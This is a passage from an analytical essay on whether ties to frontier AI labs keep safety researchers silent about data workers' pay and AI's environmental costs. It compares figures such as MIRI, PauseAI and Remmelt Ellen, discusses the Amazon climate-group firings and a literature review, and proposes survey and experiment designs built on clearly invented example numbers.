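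The writer wanted researchers to take up two questions. The first was how much energy and how many minerals AI would require if it expands while the world replaces fossil fuels, since both need copper, lithium and rare earths. The second was how a less stable world would affect AI safety, since a plan for keeping AI under human control may assume working governments and reliable electricity. Safety research already considers how AI might damage institutions, but the writer was asking about the reverse effect.

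The writer argued that safety researchers can't judge the danger of losing control without considering physical limits. Unlike the usual complaint about environmental costs, this argument doesn't require them to care about pollution instead. A researcher who puts extinction first could accept it and start work without changing her priorities. She would have less reason to study the air around one data center in Memphis, however bad it was for the residents.

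The post attributes the gap mostly to education, because mathematicians, computer scientists and philosophers seldom study how economies depend on natural resources. It also notes that the field is young and close-knit, and finally that the field's largest funder has a financial link to Anthropic. The writer does not accuse anyone of bad faith, but suspects that this link makes questions about how fast companies should expand AI harder to fund.

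At least one person inside the community has therefore made much of the same argument as the critics and asked the funder to discuss it. The post gives no example of a funder rejecting a proposal, and its evidence of the field's neglect comes largely from one research agenda. A reader could also accept its claims about education without accepting those about Anthropic, because training alone could explain why nobody raised the subject.

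Another complaint was about tone. On a forum popular with safety researchers, someone joked that AI would consume a trillion times the water in Earth's oceans. A commenter explained that the joke came from annoyance at safety writers who make fun of environmentalists for getting statistics wrong, although many of the same writers expect AI to transform the planet. The commenter suggested that the writers' op-eds should repeatedly mention that AI may use more energy within 20 years than all of civilization uses today, and may end all organic life.

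The complaint is reasonable even if the safety writers have today's numbers right. A person who expects AI to grow that much can't consistently treat its present energy use as a guide to its importance. Masley could answer that people who refuse to use a chatbot because of one prompt's energy are mistaken about the present, and that this is worth correcting whatever happens later. But a newspaper reader who sees only the correction will probably conclude that safety advocates aren't worried about AI's effect on the environment.

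### Four kinds of response

These reactions, together with the omissions and arguments described earlier, fall into four groups.

| Response | Data work | Environment |
|---|---|---|
| Silence | Rogero's case against lab jobs | The Singapore Consensus |
| Disputing the size of the harm | The comment that $2 an hour is a pretty good wage in Kenya | Masley on data centers |
| Treating it as a separate cause | The defense that preventing extinction comes first | The same defense; Masley's reference to "unrelated problems with AI" |
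| Agreement | The withdrawn forum post about OpenAI | The 2026 post about physical limits; the complaint about op-eds |

One person can give more than one of these responses. Masley disputes the harm and also treats it as separate from the risks he fears. The commenter who thought the wage was good still called the issue important. The table can't show how common each response is because it leaves out people who wrote nothing about the subject, and silence is probably the most common response by far.

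Data centers also received more attention than data workers. They prompted long essays and an argument about strategy, while the thread about Sama had six comments and a negative score. If money were keeping the safety community quiet, we would expect data centers to get less attention than data workers. But much of the writing about data centers plays down the harm, so it doesn't hurt the labs.

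A simpler explanation is that data centers affect what safety advocates already care about. They determine how fast AI can advance and where governments can monitor it, and campaigns against them compete with safety advocates for the same voters. Doubling data workers' pay would barely change the pace of AI. That would explain why the 2026 post calling for the field to take the environment seriously presented it as a problem for the control of AI, while the person who was angry about Sama appealed only to fairness.

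## Researchers with and without lab ties compared

If lab ties cause the silence, safety researchers with ties should say less about production harms than those without. Testing this prediction, one of four that follow from the critics' argument, requires counting how many researchers in each group speak about these harms and how many don't. Critics usually point to tied researchers who say nothing, which is very weak evidence without the other three counts.

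### How much silence can prove

An example with invented numbers shows why. Imagine two fields, each with 100 researchers who have lab ties and 100 who don't. In both fields, 90 of the tied researchers are silent about production harms. In field A, 85 of the untied researchers are silent too, but in field B only 30 are.

| Invented field | Silent, tied | Silent, untied | Share of silent researchers who are tied | Share of outspoken researchers who are tied |
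|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 of 100 | 85 of 100 | 51% | 40% |
| B | 90 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 75% | 12.5% |

In field A, silence is barely evidence of ties, because learning that someone is silent multiplies the odds that they have ties by only 90/85, or about 1.06. In field B, silence is strong evidence of ties, because it multiplies those odds by 90/30, or 3.

The same numbers limit how much the ties could explain. Even if the ties caused the whole gap in field A, removing them would lead only about 5 of the 100 tied researchers to speak up, and another 85 would stay silent for some other reason. In field B, removing them would lead about 60 to speak up.

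At the usual statistical standards, distinguishing a rate of 90 percent from one of 85 percent takes about 690 researchers in each group. The LessWrong estimate puts the entire safety field at about 1,100 full-time equivalents, so a real field like A is too small for the test. Distinguishing 90 percent from 30 percent takes only about a dozen in each group. A count should therefore easily detect a large effect of lab ties but may never detect a small one.

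### MIRI and PauseAI

None of the studies of AI safety described so far counted researchers this way, but real people and organizations fit each of the four combinations.

MIRI, where Rogero works, is separate from the labs and concentrates on subjects other than labor and environmental costs. It began in 2000 to speed up progress toward smarter-than-human AI, and by 2003 it had turned to the problem of controlling such a system. MIRI now regards human extinction as the default outcome if companies succeed in building one, and calls stopping AI development altogether "the only reasonable response." Its stated priority is to warn the world about this. Its staff may well have written about data workers or power plants, but neither is a main focus of its work.

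A complete stop would hardly help the labs. It would also end the growth in electricity use for training new models, along with some data workers' jobs.

PauseAI, an international campaign for a pause in developing the most dangerous AI systems, seems to have even less to lose. It reports in an undated roadmap that almost everyone who works for it is unpaid and that it has about €90,000 in the bank. The roadmap also proposes alliances with artists, parents, climate activists and unions, so the campaign has at least planned to work with people who care about labor and the environment.

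PauseAI's *AI not just coming for your job* starts with the public's worries about employment and leads to the group's own message, the possibility of human extinction. A preview version of the page adds, "This is not a campaign to save any one job." Masley sees a similar opportunity in the backlash against data centers. At best, he thinks, it could get many more people to think seriously about AI.

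In a comment on the LessWrong post *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement*, a maths teacher who is a founding director of PauseAI Australia estimated that about half of the people who join care much less about extinction than about other grievances over AI. The director wrote that when someone brings up data centers, the group tries to stick to the facts and return to extinction, because it doesn't want to become a general campaign against AI.

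A volunteer group without a lab's money can deliberately keep production harms out of its message, even though many of its members might welcome mentioning them. But the director's account may not hold for the whole movement. A safety researcher replied that PauseAI in the UK seemed quite different. A contributor to *What are some criticisms of PauseAI?*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, complains that many in the movement are trying to unite all opponents of AI, including AI ethicists.

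### Remmelt Ellen

Remmelt Ellen is the clearest example of a safety advocate outside the labs who speaks about both labor and the environment. He left effective altruism over what he calls its "overreaches" but still posts about AI safety, and he believes nobody could control a general AI well enough to keep it safe.

Ellen gives four reasons against doing safety research at OpenAI, Anthropic or DeepMind. Researchers can't invent general ways to contain AI systems as fast as other engineers make those systems more complex. Safety methods also help companies build and sell products. Commercial competition can push employees into work they never signed up for. A reputation for safety also helps a lab recruit idealists and lobby politicians. None of these reasons concerns data workers or pollution.

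In the discussion that followed, a reader defended safety jobs at labs partly because employees can blow the whistle if a company behaves recklessly. Ellen replied with a list of things employees could already expose, including the underpayment of data workers in the Global South and the pollution caused by AI hardware.

In a separate proposal, Ellen asked safety donors to pay for lawsuits against AI companies. Artists' copyright claims would come first, but later cases could use employment law to protect underpaid workers and environmental law to limit pollution from computing. He expected people who worry about extinction to like the plan because lawsuits would slow the companies down.

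He also thinks companies use AI to make money, then spend it on more factories and data centers, which use more energy and water and release more toxic chemicals, and that this cycle could end in extinction. Someone who believes this doesn't have to choose between preventing extinction and reducing production harms. So the defense from priorities depends on how a person expects extinction to happen, as well as how much they fear it.

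Other forum users were divided over the proposal. One pointed out that an AI running on nuclear power is no less dangerous than one running on coal. Another compared the safety community to an environmental group fighting a coal plant, and said such a group would be foolish to turn away neighbors who only want to protect their view. A third opposed the lawsuits, arguing that the community shouldn't ruin its relationships with the labs.

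That third objection comes close to what the critics suspect. The commenter wanted to preserve influence over the companies, which someone can want without a salary or grant at stake. If enough people think this way, outsiders can end up staying quiet about data workers to keep the labs' goodwill.

A count based only on people's best-known texts can easily misclassify them. A researcher who read only Ellen's case against lab jobs would class him as silent. A researcher who read only Gebru's Wired essay, which did not mention data workers' pay, would class her as silent too, although she co-wrote an essay about data workers the same year. Any count should therefore also cover posts and comments.

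### People inside companies

Weidinger and her colleagues showed that DeepMind employees could publish on environmental harm. Carroll of OpenAI and Scholz of Google, by contrast, warned about the race for more powerful AI in their comments on "Pacing the Frontier". With them, there is at least one example of every combination of lab ties, or none, with attention to labor and environmental costs, or none.

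| | Mostly speaks about other subjects | Speaks about production harms |
|---|---|---|
| Works at a frontier lab | Carroll and Scholz, in their comments on "Pacing the Frontier" | Weidinger, in her papers on the risks of language models |
| Works elsewhere | MIRI, in its account of its mission; PauseAI Australia, in its director's comment | Ellen, in his forum posts on whistleblowing and lawsuits |

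These examples rule out the crudest version of the critics' claim, that lab ties always silence people and independence always frees them to speak. They can't show which combinations are common. Carroll and Scholz may also have said more about production harms elsewhere, and MIRI and PauseAI each have members who disagree with one another.

Employees may voice concerns in private that they don't voice in public. In Data & Society's *Transcript Climate Conscious Tech Workers* (2026), Tamara Kneese describes interviewing people at Microsoft and Google DeepMind for a new report on technology workers and the environment. She also spoke to many who had left the industry, disillusioned because they thought managers were hiding the companies' effects on the environment and on communities. Perhaps none of the interviewees were safety researchers, but if employees who care about the environment tend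 to quit, the ones who remain will look indifferent.

Dismissals have the same effect. *The Exploited Labor Behind Artificial Intelligence*, a 2022 essay by Williams, Miceli and Gebru in Noema magazine, describes the case of Emily Cunningham and Maren Costa, two Amazon designers who helped found a climate group there. In 2019 more than 8,700 employees signed the group's open letter to Jeff Bezos, and by the group's count over 3,000 walked out in a global climate strike. Amazon then promised to reach net-zero carbon emissions by 2040. Cunningham and Costa say the company disciplined them after the strike and threatened to fire them.

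Amazon did fire them early in the pandemic, hours after another member invited office staff to hear warehouse workers describe their conditions. The National Labor Relations Board found the firings illegal, and Amazon later settled with both women. Williams and colleagues conclude that executives most fear highly paid employees who side with low-paid ones.

If they are right, labor is a riskier subject for an employee than the environment. Going by the sums at stake for a lab, one would expect the opposite. Amazon is a single case, though, and the two women were organizing colleagues rather than publishing research. A lab might tolerate a paper on data workers' wages and still object to a petition about those wages.

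A count of Amazon's outspoken employees in 2021 would have missed Cunningham and Costa, who no longer worked there. Counting at one moment therefore makes employees look quieter than they were and outsiders look more outspoken. The critics could fairly call the departure of outspoken employees an effect of employment, but it only affects who stays in the job, so it can't explain why the employees who remained never raised the subject.

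### How much scholars outside AI safety write

Research on AI's effects in general gives a rough idea of how often people write about production harms when the subject is closer to their job. *The impacts of artificial intelligence on environmental sustainability and human well-being* (Luna Carmeno, Domingos and O'Neill, 2026) reviews 1,291 studies published since 2010, 523 about the environment and 768 about human well-being. It sorts the effects by whether they come from making and running AI, from particular uses of it, or from wider changes in society.

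Only 1 percent of the well-being studies (between 4 and 11) dealt with making and running AI. They covered precarious data work in poorer countries, people who supply data without payment, and communities near mines and data centers. Of the environmental studies, 58 percent were about particular uses and 11 percent about wider changes. The remaining studies, roughly 31 percent or about 160, were about the environmental impact of computing itself.

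Luna Carmeno and colleagues didn't record who employed or funded the researchers whose studies they reviewed, so we can't use their review to compare researchers with and without lab ties. If 99 percent of the studies on how AI affects people leave out the people who make it, studies by researchers with lab ties can hardly leave them out much more often. The share of scholars who have never written about these workers is probably lower than 99 percent, because one scholar can write many papers. Even so, the environment is a better subject than labor for this comparison, because researchers without lab ties write about it often enough for a gap to be visible.

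A test of whether lab ties keep researchers quiet about environmental costs would need to separate papers on efficiency from papers on harm. Of the studies on the costs of computing, 69 percent took a positive view, partly because many reported gains in efficiency, which labs welcome. Papers on total consumption, or on who breathes the fumes from a data center's turbines, would be a fairer test. Papers on water are another possibility, but fewer than 5 percent of the environmental studies considered it, so the numbers would be almost as small as those for labor.

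The review also has gaps. Its main searches stopped at the end of 2024 and concentrated on effects such as health, income and employment. They could have missed studies of "crowdwork" or "annotation" that never mention AI's impact on well-being.

Still, scholars who campaign for data workers have the same impression of their own field. Williams and colleagues write in their essay that labor exploitation "is not central to the discourse" on ethical AI. They say researchers have mostly tried to remove bias from data and make models fair and transparent, and they want the field to support workers' organizing across borders instead.

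The essay doesn't attribute this neglect to money from companies, although technology companies did sponsor the main ethics conference. Its account of ImageNet suggests another cause, which is that academics with no connection to a frontier lab also benefited from cheap labeling. Through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, a thousand people could each label a thousand images at a price that even a university could afford. The essay asks researchers to reflect on how they have used crowdworkers to advance their own careers.

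That gives many researchers without lab ties their own reason not to look closely at labelers' pay. A professor's grant that covers 10,000 labels at today's price would cover only 5,000 if the price doubled.

### Why a gap could mislead

A count could find the pattern of field B, where 90 percent of tied researchers and 30 percent of untied ones are silent, even if the labs had influenced no one. For example, every researcher who puts extinction first might be silent while everyone else speaks up, whoever pays them. If 90 of the 100 tied researchers and 30 of the 100 untied ones put extinction first, the result would be field B.

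People's views can also affect where they choose to work. Shaastra, a magazine published by the Indian university IIT Madras, mentions a woman named Meyers who grew worried about the environmental and labor costs of the AI she was building. She left to study technology policy and AI safety, and began freelancing for We and AI, a British nonprofit. Her opinions led her to leave, but counting her as outspoken and without lab ties would make it seem that independence had freed her to speak. Her case also shows that concern about production harms can bring a person into AI safety.

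A small gap between tied and untied researchers could mislead too. If labs and their investors helped spread a set of priorities through the whole field, researchers without any lab money would hold them as well. Both groups would then be equally silent, as in field A, and the labs would still be partly responsible. To detect that influence, one would have to compare AI safety with a field the labs never influenced, or with safety research from before the labs existed, though there were hardly any production harms to discuss then.

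Belief in extinction risk doesn't by itself determine what someone writes about. Ellen holds that belief and speaks about data workers. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists is best known for its Doomsday Clock, a symbol of how close humanity is to destroying itself. Yet its *The dirty parts of the computing world, revisited* (2026) cites reports on pollution from Musk's data center in Memphis and on AI's water use. A survey should therefore ask researchers how they rank specific harms, as well as whether they fear extinction.

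The line between researchers with and without lab ties is also blurry. Uuk has written about environmental harm, but his employer, the Future of Life Institute, once took money from Moskovitz and Tuna. Ellen has no lab job, but he has appealed for donations to AI Safety Camp, a program for new researchers, and a donor to it could own shares in a lab. Grouping both men with a scholar who has never taken money from the AI world would hide differences that matter to the critics.

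Researchers can also raise labor or environmental costs briefly or at length. *What risks does AI pose?* (Jones, 2024) lists worker exploitation among the present risks of AI, alongside disinformation and invasions of privacy, before turning to bioterrorism and war. Anyone comparing researchers with and without lab ties should decide whether an item in a list counts as speaking up before checking who employs each researcher.

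### A study that could separate the explanations

The best evidence would come from following the same people as they move in and out of the labs. Researchers could recruit a few hundred people who are about to apply for safety jobs, some at labs and some elsewhere. Before starting work, each person would privately rank AI's labor and environmental costs against its other risks, estimate the chance of extinction from AI, and say what they know about data labelers' pay. They would answer the same questions every year for several years, while the research team collected their papers, blog posts and signed letters.

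People who never wanted a lab job are the wrong comparison group for those who join a lab, because they may care about different things. People who turned down an offer are a better comparison, and people who narrowly missed one are better still, because luck played a larger part in whether they joined.

Each explanation predicts a different result:

| Explanation | Private concern before the job, compared with similar people who didn't join | Private concern after joining | Public statements after joining |
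|---|---|---|---|
| The lab puts pressure on its staff | Same | Unchanged | Fewer |
| The lab changes people's minds | Same | Lower | Fewer |
| People choose employers who share their priorities | Lower | Unchanged | As few as before |
| The whole field shares the same priorities | Same, and low | Unchanged | As few as before |

The most useful thing to measure is the gap between researchers' private concern and their public statements, because only the pressure explanation predicts that people will still care about data workers after they stop writing about them. The private answers would have to be confidential, and Kneese's interviews suggest that at least some technology employees will talk honestly to an outsider.

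An experiment could check the result without waiting years. Researchers could ask lab employees to sign a letter calling for better pay and counseling for data workers, and randomly give each employee either a version addressed to the outsourcing firms that hire the workers or one that names the frontier labs. If many employees signed the first version but few signed the second, they would evidently care about the workers but be reluctant to criticize their employer. If hardly anyone signed either, they would probably just have other priorities. Because the versions would be assigned at random, employees' choice of employer couldn't explain a difference in how many signed each one.

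The study that follows people over time would need about 120 people in each group to reliably detect a difference if 30 percent of the comparison group spoke publicly about production harms and 15 percent of those who joined a lab did. The field is so small that labs may take several years to hire that many people from it, and only a few of those hires would have a counterpart who narrowly missed the same job. The labs could make the study much easier by sharing lists of their finalists, but a lab that did keep its staff quiet would have little reason to help.
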